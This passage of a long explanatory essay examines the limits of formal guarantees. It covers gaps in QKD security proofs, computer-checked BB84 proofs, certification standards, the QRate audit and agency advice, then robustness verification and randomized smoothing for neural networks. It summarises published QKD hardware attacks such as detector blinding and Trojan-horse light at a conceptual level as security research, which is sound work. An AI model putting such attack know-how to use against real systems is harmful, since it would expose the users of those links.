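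Another gap concerns sifting. Most proofs assume that Alice sends a fixed number of pulses and that she and Bob make no announcements until the last one has arrived. In practice, they may make announcements as they go and stop once they have enough detections. Eve then learns about earlier pulses before she has to decide what to do with later ones. Pfister and colleagues pointed this out in 2016, but Tupkary and colleagues report that many papers analyse such protocols with methods that are valid only if all announcements come at the end.

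The rules for aborting cause a similar problem. Some published key rates are valid only if Alice and Bob accept a single observed result, such as an error rate of exactly 3%, and abort on any other. With 100,000 test bits, a line with no eavesdropper and a true error rate of 3% would produce exactly 3,000 errors less than 1% of the time, so Alice and Bob would nearly always abort.

Error correction is a third source of mistakes. Many papers subtract from the key only the number of bits that Alice and Bob revealed in a given run. But if that number varies, it also gives Eve information, because she can simulate the procedure on every possible pair of strings and rule out the pairs that would have needed a different number of bits. Suppose Alice may send up to 200,000 bits and sends 190,000. A proof for a key of fixed length should subtract 200,001 bits, which is enough to label every message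 she could have sent.

These gaps mean that nobody has proved the stated key length for the protocol that Alice and Bob ran, though the gaps don't necessarily give Eve a way to learn the key.

### A flaw in a standard technique

The clearest mathematical error was in the postselection technique, which Matthias Christandl, Robert König and Renato Renner published in 2009. The technique extends a proof against identical and independent attacks to cover every attack, but it shortens the key and increases epsilon.

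One step of the argument gives Eve some extra information. Christandl and colleagues claimed that this would not increase the distance between the real key and an ideal one if Alice and Bob shortened the key by a suitable amount. But the lemma they relied on shows only that the upper bound on the distance doesn't increase. A distance that is at most 10 both before and after a change could still have grown from 3 to 9.

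*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (Ben-Shahar, Morag and colleagues, 2026) credits Belzig with first identifying the gap, in a 2020 master's thesis. Nahar and colleagues closed it in 2024, but with a weaker security bound than the original paper claimed.

Even when used correctly, the technique is expensive. In the version that Ben-Shahar and colleagues use for BB84, most of epsilon grows by a factor of

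(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) / 6,

where n is the number of rounds that Alice and Bob keep for the key and the tests. For 1.1 million rounds, this is about 2 × 10¹⁷. To reach a final epsilon of 10⁻¹⁰, the simpler proof therefore has to achieve less than 10⁻²⁷.

### One proof and its repairs

A single paper can have all three kinds of problem. In 2014 Lim and colleagues published the first proof for decoy-state BB84 that used an entropic uncertainty relation. (This is not the paper on randomly varied detector efficiency.) Under this relation, the better Bob could predict Alice's results in one basis, the less Eve can know about her results in the other. Alice and Bob can therefore use the error rate in their test rounds to calculate an upper limit on what Eve knows about the key. Tupkary and colleagues list 15 later papers that rely on this proof or a refinement of it, including a report of QKD over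 421 km of fibre.

They found several faults in the 2014 proof. Its estimate of the errors that determine Eve's knowledge uses an approximation, so it isn't a true bound. The proof doesn't properly specify the quantum state it applies the uncertainty relation to. It also doesn't properly handle the announcements Alice and Bob make during transmission, or the fact that they choose the key length from their data. It subtracts only the error-correction bits that were revealed. It assumes a perfect source and a chance of detection that doesn't depend on Bob's basis, and real equipment achieves neither exactly.

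The 2018 refinement by Rusca and colleagues reduced the number of pulse intensities from three to two. It has all of these faults and two more. The calculation uses the number of errors in the key bits, but the paper doesn't explain how Alice and Bob learn this number. If Bob works it out during error correction, the decision to accept the key depends on measurements in one particular basis, which makes the uncertainty relation harder to apply.

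*A consolidated and accessible security proof for finite-size decoy-state quantum key distribution* (2024) was written to present both proofs more clearly. According to Tupkary and colleagues, its first version repeated the proofs' mistakes, and later revisions corrected most of them. The paper still assumes ideal sources and equal chances of detection in both bases.

A 2025 paper by Tupkary, Nahar, Sinha and Lütkenhaus corrected the technical errors and also allowed for detectors that differ slightly. In the thesis that includes this work, Tupkary says the detector problem had been open for nearly two decades. The new proof still requires perfect signal states and covers only detectors that nearly satisfy the old assumption.

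Tupkary and colleagues conclude that the core of the 2014 result still holds after these corrections. Three of the review's five authors also wrote the 2025 repair, so they are partly judging their own work, but they are candid about what the repair leaves out.

### Two attempts at a complete proof

Mizutani and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by replacing most of the verbal explanation with mathematics. They use flowcharts to specify what Alice and Bob do and when they announce it, and represent each operation as a mathematical map. They argue that no earlier work had rigorously justified the key rate for this protocol. Yet their rate is close to the earlier ones, which suggests that the gaps in the earlier proofs had little effect on the result. Their proof still relies on demanding assumptions, including perfectly prepared pulses and a classical channel that never disconnects.

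In January 2026 Tupkary, Nahar, Arqand, Tan and Lütkenhaus released another proof intended to be complete. They use a recent theorem to bound Eve's uncertainty round by round, without assuming that she attacks every round in the same way. The theorem also allows for announcements during transmission. Tupkary says that others can easily modify the proof to include device imperfections and side channels.

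Neither proof has yet had as much scrutiny as older ones. Full public proofs of the round-by-round theorem appeared only in 2025, and Tupkary and colleagues say the theorem has not been checked enough. The January proof is also a chapter of Tupkary's thesis. The examiners who accepted it included Marco Tomamichel, whose work underlies the finite-length formula used earlier. Their acceptance is meaningful evidence, but it does not replace years of attempts by other researchers to find mistakes. The latest version of the review describes both proofs as still under scrutiny.

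### Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof with a small, trusted core. In October 2026, two teams announced security proofs for BB84 checked this way, and each says its proof is the first complete one to its knowledge. Deng and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq, and Ben-Shahar and colleagues used Lean.

Deng and colleagues formalised a 2012 proof by Tomamichel and colleagues. They had to reconcile the conventions of six theoretical works that the proof depends on. They found that the published argument left out some necessary conditions, one of which revealed a missing branch of the proof. After filling these gaps, they obtained the same bound on the key's length.

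Ben-Shahar and colleagues had language models write most of the formal proof under human direction. The Lean core checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not whether the theorem describes the intended protocol. People had to check that, and they caught a serious mistake. In an earlier version, the models had defined the final key as a hash of Alice's string and Bob's string combined. Neither of them has both strings, so even a correct proof would have been about a protocol that nobody could run.

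The team responded by designing a formal language for protocols. Each step must be either something one party does to their own data or a public announcement, so nobody can write a protocol in which Alice uses information she doesn't have. This rules out one kind of mismatch, but people still have to check that the rest of the description is right.

The definition of security also had a weakness. A protocol that always aborts counts as perfectly secure because it never produces a bad key. Ben-Shahar and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which bounds how often the protocol aborts on an honest line.

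The formal work revealed assumptions that earlier papers had left unstated. The team also lowered the upper limit on one quantity in the calculation for finite runs from about 5.39 to 1.62. By their formula, this cuts the main part of the penalty for a finite run by about 45%.

Both computer-checked proofs apply to a more idealised protocol than the one used in practice, and neither covers the weak laser pulses of ordinary commercial systems. Ben-Shahar and colleagues say that an extension to decoy states would need suitable models of the source, the losses and the detectors. People are still checking the proofs for the practical protocol.

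### Does epsilon promise enough?

Some critics argue that even a valid proof guarantees less than people think. In *Security of Quantum Key Distribution*, Yuen (2016) objects that researchers misinterpret epsilon. It measures the distance between a real key and an ideal one, but users need to know how likely Eve is to guess all or part of the key. Her chance of guessing all of a perfect 500,000-bit key is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, while an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁰ guarantees only that her chance is at most about 10⁻¹⁰.

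Renner replied to an earlier version of this criticism in 2012. According to Yuen, Renner's basic point was that a distance of 10⁻²⁰ is enough for security.

The mathematics supports Renner on the practical question. As Tupkary and colleagues note, the trace distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event with the real key and with an ideal one. Whether Eve wants the whole key, a single bit or the rest of a message she partly knows, the chance that Alice and Bob accept a key and she succeeds is at most epsilon higher than it would be with an ideal key. Yuen is right that epsilon isn't literally a probability of failure, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who can tolerate an additional risk of 10⁻²⁰.

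Yuen also argues that 10⁻²⁰ is inadequate for a system that uses a vast number of keys, and that it was ten orders of magnitude smaller than QKD could achieve. The epsilons do add up, but for a billion keys at 10⁻²⁰ the total is only 10⁻¹¹. A value of 10⁻²⁰ is also achievable in principle. In the earlier example with a million key bits and ideal equipment, setting both epsilons to 10⁻²⁰ would still leave about 508,000 bits of key.

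Yuen also wrote that the proofs had not treated error correction rigorously. That complaint has held up better, since Tupkary and colleagues documented several such problems nearly a decade later.

### Can any laboratory satisfy the assumptions?

Bernstein's objection about radio emissions also raises a more general logical problem. The theorem "if the laboratory is closed, the key is secret" could be true even if no closed laboratory can exist, but then it wouldn't apply to any real key. Bernstein argues that people who state a theorem should show, or at least plausibly conjecture, that something satisfies its conditions. Bernstein thinks nobody has done this for QKD, because the proofs never specify how Alice and Bob physically make and store their secret choices.

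The most far-reaching version of the argument uses the holographic principle, an idea from theoretical physics that events inside a region can be fully described by what happens on a distant surface. Bernstein suggests that if this is true, an attacker with enough resources could read any physically stored secret from outside. This is speculative, but the ordinary physics of radio waves is enough to challenge the claim that a laboratory leaks nothing.

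Bernstein considers several common replies, including that the signal would be too weak to detect and that leaks are flaws in particular devices that better engineering will remove. Either may be true of a given system, but neither makes security a consequence of the laws of physics. Device-independent QKD doesn't help, since it also needs laboratories that don't leak.

The best answer is to stop claiming that the laboratory is perfectly closed. Some of the proofs described in the previous section allow for a side channel of limited size and shorten the key accordingly. If theorists can do the same for radio emissions, Alice and Bob need only show that the leak stays below a stated limit, which real equipment might achieve. Bernstein doubts that such leaks are even approximately negligible against a sufficiently well-equipped attacker, and recommends studying what an attack would cost and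 making it more expensive. Measurements can help to resolve this disagreement.

### Wrong proofs or wrong models?

All the demonstrated breaks in the preceding sections came from wrong models. Even ID Quantique's randomly varied efficiency, which had its own security analysis, failed because of a false assumption about the detectors, not a mistake in the formula. The errors in the proofs affected how much key Alice and Bob could justify, and theorists have repaired the main ones, usually by accepting a shorter key or a larger epsilon.

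This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because experiments are much better at finding faulty hardware than faulty proofs. Suppose a mathematical mistake meant the true epsilon was 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. A link that makes a key every second could then produce a bad key about every 12 days instead of every 300 years, and Alice and Bob would see nothing unusual.

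## What does certification of a quantum system cover?

Manufacturers and several governments hope that certification will establish whether QKD equipment matches the model in its security proof. In certification, an accredited body evaluates a product and confirms that it meets a published standard.

To certify a quantum system, an evaluator examines an actual device but can try only a limited number of attacks on it, whereas a proof covers every possible attack on a model. A correct proof also stays correct, but a product can change with every update. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) explains that certification shows what somebody evaluated, in which version and configuration, and not whether the product is secure today.

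Quantum key distribution (QKD) needs both measurement and proof. An evaluator can measure how much light leaks out of Alice's device, but needs a proof to determine how much shorter the key must be as a result.

### What the standards ask for

The two main standards for QKD build on the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer describes what its product protects, against which threats and under which conditions. A laboratory tests those claims, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

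The international standards organisation ISO (2023) applies this framework to QKD in ISO/IEC 23837. Part 1 sets baseline requirements for the optical components, the ordinary network components and the whole implementation of the protocol. Part 2, according to ISO, describes how to test them.

ETSI, a European standards body, published a protection profile for QKD in the same year. A protection profile is a template of requirements for a whole class of products. *Quantum Key Distribution (QKD); Common Criteria Protection Profile* (Gramegna and Degiovanni, 2023) covers a pair of modules that run a prepare-and-measure protocol, such as BB84, over a direct link. It doesn't cover entanglement-based systems or networks that pass keys through intermediate stations. Its requirements end where the modules output the final key, so they also don't cover what Alice and Bob do with the key afterwards.

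Deutsche Telekom drafted the profile for Germany's information security agency, BSI, which then certified it. The certificate covers only this template, so each product still needs its own. The profile requires a fairly thorough review of the product's design and testing, and the strictest level of vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria, at which the product must resist attackers with "high" attack potential.

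Attack potential is a score for how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. A product can pass despite a known flaw if exploiting it would take more than the "high" level, whereas a security proof has no exception for flaws that are hard to exploit.

The difference matters a great deal for QKD. *Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes*, the audit of a QRate system mentioned earlier, tried to rate that system's vulnerabilities on ISO's scale, and all of them came out at the top or beyond it. Even an attack that QKD researchers regard as easy needs several experts, more than six months and custom-built equipment. In principle, then, a system could pass with a flaw that gives Eve the entire key, provided the attack is difficult enough. The auditors concluded that ISO's values need adjusting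 before they suit QKD.

### Which products have passed?

South Korea has made the most public progress in certifying quantum encryption equipment. In February 2024, the telecoms company LG Uplus announced a certificate for transmission equipment with quantum encryption functions (Asia Business Daily, *LGU+ Achieves Korea's First Quantum Communication Encryption Equipment Certification*). In January 2025, ID Quantique (2025) announced that South Korea's National Intelligence Service had approved its Clavis XG, which the company calls the first QKD product in the world to obtain a national security certification. *First QKD cryptographic system certified* (2025), from Germany's research network DFN, also reports the approval.

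The Korean evaluation took several years and covered the optics, the digital electronics and the key-management software. However, ID Quantique's *Clavis XG Series QKD obtains National Security Certification* doesn't list the attacks the evaluators tried, so outsiders can't tell which known loopholes they ruled out.

The Clavis XG runs BB84. Another ID Quantique line used a protocol called coherent one-way, which had no general security proof when sales began in 2014. According to the QRate audit, researchers later found attacks on the original version of the protocol that severely limit its key rate and range. Hardware testing could not have fixed this weakness because it was in the protocol itself.

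In August 2026, Quantum Computing Report (2026) wrote that ELVIS, an entanglement-based system from Quantum Optics Jena, had completed an evaluation under ISO/IEC 23837. The report mentions no certificate. The German testing company TÜVIT spent three months on six tests and found no major weakness. The press release says the tests targeted lasers, detectors and other optical elements. The test method came from a German research project, and Fraunhofer HHI's *QuNET+BlueCert* lists both TÜVIT and Quantum Optics Jena as partners in it. Evaluators and manufacturers probably have to work together while a method is new, but a later test by a laboratory outside the project would be stronger evidence.

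The European Union is building a testing laboratory called Nostradamus, which was due to begin operating in 2026. *EU Funds QKD Certification Push With QUARTERNEXT* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a four-year project that will supply the laboratory with hardware to test. In July 2026, Ivezic, a security consultant, still listed products certified under the new protection profiles among the developments to watch for.

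### Inside one audit

The QRate audit is unusually informative because manufacturers and agencies rarely publish the details of an evaluation. It describes preparation for certification in Russia, where the certification itself is classified. Two authors list QRate among their affiliations, although neither analysed the vulnerabilities. The company reviewed the paper before publication.

The system was an industrial prototype from 2021 that used BB84 with decoy states. The auditors divided it into layers, following the path that information takes through it. They examined the lowest four in full: the optics, the analogue electronics, the software that drives and calibrates the components, and the operating cycle. They only commented on the next layer, where the software turns detector clicks into a key, because it was mostly outside their expertise. Their first analysis relied mainly on documents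 and talks with engineers, and they had tested the hardware for only a few vulnerabilities. They asked QRate for a complete system to experiment on because documents could not make them familiar enough with it.

To decide what QRate should fix first, they gave each issue 0 or 1 point on each of three questions.

- Does the loophole exist, or probably exist, in this system?
- Could Eve exploit it with today's technology?
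- Would she learn all or nearly all of the key?

A total of 3 means high risk, 2 medium, and 0 or 1 low. Avalanche photodiodes, for instance, emit a little light when they detect a photon, and that light can reveal which detector clicked. The effect exists and Eve could measure it today, but it would expose only part of the key, so it scores 2. The audit rated its 15 issues as follows.

| Risk | Issues |
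|---|---|
| High | Control of the detectors with bright light; mismatched detectors; dead times that don't coincide; calibration over a channel Eve controls |
| Medium | Modulators that change under outside light; laser damage; light emitted by the detectors; tampering by suppliers |
| Low | Trojan-horse light; outside light reaching Alice's power meter; correlations between successive pulses; imperfectly prepared states; random numbers that come from a formula |
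| Already solved | Choice of protocol; laser seeding |

These ratings measure how urgent a repair is, not how far the system is from satisfying a proof. The Trojan-horse attack scored 0 on all three questions, but the auditors also calculated what a proof would require. They assumed that Eve could send up to 100 watts down the fibre, or about 2.5 trillion photons for each of Alice's pulses. From the components' data sheets, they estimated that about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ photons per pulse would come back out. Under the best available proof, a leak of that size leaves no secret key over most distances. QRate would need to reduce the leak by a factor of more than 10,000 to approach the key rate of a perfect device.

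Even that calculation holds only at the system's normal operating wavelength. Component makers don't measure their products across the whole range of wavelengths Eve could use, because their other customers don't need those measurements. The auditors found that one isolator, a model QRate didn't use, weakened light by a factor of about a million at 1,550 nanometres but only about 13 at 1,150.

### How QRate fixed the high-risk issues

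Calibration was the one problem the auditors didn't know how to solve. The prototype set the timing and working points of several components by sending test signals through the fibre, so Eve could interfere with all of these settings. At the extreme, she might trick Alice and Bob into using a single basis while they believed they were using two. She could then measure every photon correctly and learn the whole key without causing an error. Alice and Bob could notice this by checking the rounds in which their bases supposedly differed, since Bob's results there would no longer be random. But BB84 discards those rounds, and QRate's software didn't check them.

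QRate stopped calibrating Alice's modulators through the fibre. It now sets one using Alice's own power meter and the other once, at the factory, for the life of the system. Eve no longer has access to the procedure, but the factory setting must stay correct for years.

To deal with mismatched detectors, Bob now randomly swaps which detector stands for 0. The auditors pointed out that the swap then becomes a secret that Eve might read with Trojan-horse light, and that no published proof showed how much isolation Bob would need to prevent this. They also weren't sure that swapping was enough if Eve could still influence the timing of Bob's detectors.

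QRate closed the gap in dead times by changing the software to discard clicks that come too soon after another click. The auditors had recommended this change for a system without random swapping, and said the dead-time attack would have to be examined again if swapping were added. QRate also added swapping, and the paper's account of the repairs doesn't mention a new examination.

The detectors received a current monitor, which reliably caught continuous blinding but missed pulsed blinding, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. QRate built a faster monitor, which the auditors were still testing when they published. They conclude that the system "seems to be secure", subject to testing of the final version. That is a reasonable statement about progress, but the most serious issue on the list did not yet have a tested repair.

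### A list that keeps growing

The original list had 14 issues. In mid-2022, months after completing their first analysis, the auditors learned of the new light-injection attack on modulators and added it. In 2023, they added a note that somebody had published an explicit attack through the power meter, which slightly raised that risk.

The list still omits radio emissions, as well as the link between pulse brightness and click time that Zaitsev and colleagues later found in detectors designed by QRate. Fujiwara and colleagues hope that their radio measurements will inform standards for the sites that house QKD equipment. Their shielding depended on a closed rack door, so an evaluator would have to consider not only the device but also the rack and how people use it.

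### No proof covers all the flaws together

At least five of the attacks on the list require a correction to the formula for the key's length. Theorists have worked out many such corrections, but usually for only one or a few flaws at a time. The auditors found no proof that covers every flaw on their list, and call deriving one an open and very difficult problem. Existing proofs did not seem to cover some of the newer attacks, including those on the modulators.

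Their first idea was to calculate each correction separately and add them up. Several theorists they consulted conceded that this might be roughly right, but "no one really liked it". Each correction assumes that the rest of the device is perfect, but flaws can reinforce each other. For example, random swapping removes the effect of mismatched detectors only while the swaps stay secret, so the correct allowance for the mismatch depends on how much Trojan-horse light gets through.

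The auditors settled on a working rule instead. QRate should improve the hardware until each flaw, considered alone, would reduce the key rate by less than 1%. The system can then use the formula for perfect equipment. The auditors chose the 1% figure arbitrarily, and elsewhere they suggest that a 10% reduction might be acceptable for Trojan-horse light. They admit that there is "no strict proof" that the rule works, and call it the best practice currently available.

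A 1% error in key length can make a large difference to epsilon. Suppose the correct analysis of a single flaw allows a key of 495,000 bits, but the system outputs 500,000. The proof then gives no useful bound on what Eve knows. If she knows even one bit of the key with certainty, the key's trace distance from an ideal key is at least 1/2, compared with a target such as 10⁻¹⁰. Shortening the key by 1% would be a small loss, but it would restore the guarantee only if that flaw were the only one.

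The auditors accept the gap because Eve could learn something from the extra 1% only by carrying out a perfect, optimal attack on the entire exchange, which they consider unrealistic. They are probably right about present-day attackers. But their argument depends on what Eve can build, and QKD's proofs were supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

### What government agencies advise

Most Western security agencies advise against relying on QKD. They recommend post-quantum cryptography, meaning new algorithms that run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum computers.

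In 2020, the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed five limitations of quantum key distribution (QKD) in *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*. QKD can't authenticate the sender, so it needs either a pre-shared key or conventional cryptography. It needs special hardware, which is hard to upgrade or patch. Networks often depend on intermediate stations that users must trust. Real systems are difficult to validate, because cryptography tolerates far less error than most engineering. And because QKD is so sensitive to eavesdropping, an attacker can easily stop it from producing keys. The agency wrote that it did not expect to certify any QKD product for national security systems unless these limitations were overcome.

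Ivezic (2026), in *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case*, reports that an October 2026 statement from the NSA maintains its position against QKD and adds that the security of a certified system can erode in the field. The laser-damage experiments showed an extreme form of this erosion. In FedTech's *How QKD Detects Eavesdropping* (2026), Britta Hale, who directs post-quantum cryptography in the US Department of Defense's information office, says that QKD doesn't meet the department's requirements as a stand-alone way to distribute keys.

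Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has likewise declined to support QKD for government or military use, according to *EU Funds QKD Certification Push With QUARTERNEXT*. The same article summarises a January 2024 joint paper by the French, German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies and the Swedish Armed Forces. They judged that QKD suits only certain niche uses and that its security is not yet mature enough, and they gave priority to post-quantum cryptography.

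Germany's BSI signed that paper and also commissioned the protection profile, and the two actions are compatible. In TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-first Protection Profile for quantum key distribution*, BSI's Günther Welsch says QKD could supplement post-quantum cryptography in some cases, and that trustworthy devices first need suitable requirements and evaluation criteria.

Renato Renner, who helped develop the modern security proofs, and Ramona Wolf replied to the NSA in *The Debate over QKD* (2023). They argue that some of the NSA's objections are unjustified, and that others are real problems now but should be solved in the foreseeable future.

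The objection about authentication is weaker than it looks, because QKD needs authentication only while the protocol runs. The QRate auditors note that Alice and Bob could publish their initial authentication key after the first run without endangering the key they had made. An attacker who breaks the authentication method ten years later therefore can't use that break to recover the key. The objection about validation is much stronger. Evaluators have made progress since 2020, with an approval in South Korea and a published test in Germany, but the QRate auditors still had no proof that covered the device they were auditing.

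Post-quantum cryptography, the agencies' preferred alternative, has no proof of the kind QKD offers, and in 2026 AI gave them a reason to worry about it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that weaknesses they had reported to the US government posed no immediate threat to the public. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but urged businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.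 If one of those algorithms fails later, anyone who recorded the traffic may be able to read it, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. A QKD key doesn't have this weakness, though a QKD link that relies on a signature scheme for authentication would be open to attack once that scheme was broken. This favours deriving each final key from both a QKD key and a post-quantum one, so that Eve has to defeat both methods. SecurityBrief UK's *KETS warns US on quantum plan, urges PQC plus QKD mix* (2026) reports the same recommendation from KETS, a company with a commercial interest in QKD. The NSA instead recommends building systems that can switch algorithms quickly, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, which is easier to do with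 software than with lasers and detectors.

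## What do formal guarantees about AI systems state, and what do they assume?

A formal guarantee about an AI system has the same structure as a security proof for QKD: the system has a certain property if certain assumptions are true. The narrowest guarantees cover one image classifier and one picture, while the broadest proposals cover everything an AI system might do to the world.

### Robustness by bound propagation

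Someone who knows how an image classifier works can usually change the label it gives a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that, for one particular picture, no alteration up to a stated size will change the label.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a formal statement of the problem. A neural network f computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. If an input x* has the label y, the verifier has to prove that

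f(x)_y ≥ f(x)_i for every label i and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

The system here is a network with fixed weights, and the property is that it gives every input in a small region the same label. The guarantee assumes that the real input lies in that region and that the network in use computes f. This ε is a distance, unlike the epsilon of QKD. Under ℓ∞, the most common measure of distance, it is the largest change allowed in any single pixel value.

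The region contains far too many pictures to test one by one. Bound propagation instead works through the network layer by layer and computes a range that must contain each neuron's value. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, then its outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The verifier does the same to the bounds.

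*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of this method's weakness. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, another computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. (The example leaves out ReLU.) Each neuron's value lies between −2 and 2, so the interval bounds put z between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The bounds are too wide because the method treats the neurons as independent, as if x₂ could be −1 in one and 1 in the other.

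Suppose the network labels a picture "stop sign" whenever z + 3.5 is positive. The true minimum of z + 3.5 is 1.5, so the label never changes. But the interval bounds allow a value as low as −0.5, so the verifier can only return "unknown". It can fix this by splitting the range of x₂ at 0. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, then y₁ is at least −2 and y₂ at least −1, so z is at least −3. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, the two limits swap and z is again at least −3. In both halves z + 3.5 is at least 0.5, which proves that the label never changes.

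This is called branch and bound. Another improvement, CROWN, expresses each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so x₂ cancels immediately. The best verifiers combine branch and bound with CROWN.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of its target, and complete if it can prove every true property of that target. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete. Adding branch and bound can make a verifier complete, but it may take a very long time to finish. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance of such a problem.

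Neural network verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. The networks in the latest round ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

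A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in a set whose networks have up to 37 million parameters but at most 308 inputs. It settled only 80% of the problems for two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. Problems also vary greatly even for the same network. For the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, some problems allow a change to a single pixel and others a change to all 150,528 pixel values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

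Researchers can train a network to be easier to certify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of test pictures, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN can prove that it stays the same under any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value. A version trained for changes of up to 8 levels labels 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% are both correct and proven to keep their label under changes of that size.

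Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone fill about 4 gigabytes before the verifier computes any bounds. Splitting the work between two graphics processors almost halved the peak memory for such a network. Tight bounds for ordinary straight-line distance, ℓ₂, are also a significant open challenge for large networks, according to Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They tested their improved method on five networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

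Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds its results, and the order of its operations can affect the answer. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, which can't store 2²⁴ + 1, but 1 in double precision. Many verifiers control the rounding in their own calculations, which makes them sound for the ideal network but not necessarily for the deployed one.

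### Randomized smoothing

Unlike bound propagation, which has to follow every neuron, randomized smoothing needs no information about the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. However, it certifies a modified classifier instead of the original.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f. To label a picture x, the smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f for a label, and repeats this many times. In the ideal version, g returns the label that f is most likely to give. If that label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g gives the same label to every picture within the ℓ₂ distance

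R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 with probability 99%. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, people often use the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof covers even the worst possible f. If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance d, the noisy copies all shift by d too, and the probability of the top label can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 1 leaves it at 63% or more. At 1.16 it could fall to 50%, and beyond that another label might win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger radius can't be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

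*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula can certify a picture even when p_A is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula certifies a radius of about 0.26, while the simpler formula does not certify any radius.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 30 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 100 pixel values, or less than one level in each of the 150,528 values of a standard colour picture. A sticker on a road sign or a slight rotation of the camera usually changes the picture by much more than the radius allows. The certificate also shows only that small changes won't alter the label, which may itself be wrong.

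Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The bound fails with probability at most 0.1%. To certify p_A = 0.99, about 99.1% of the copies must get the same label. Even if all of them do, the radius can't exceed about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Like epsilon in QKD, the 0.1% limits the chance of an unlucky sample but doesn't cover software errors.

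The 2019 experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49%, and certifying each picture took 110 seconds. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12%. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using a second model to remove the noise before classifying the picture.

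In everyday use, g would rely on far fewer copies and give no label if the vote was close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius might deliberately make the vote close. The classifier might then often give no label, though it would rarely give a wrong one.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people whose data an algorithm uses, for example to train a model. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. In the version now in common use, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

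Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of outputs S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The system is the algorithm, and the property is that no single record has much influence on what comes out.

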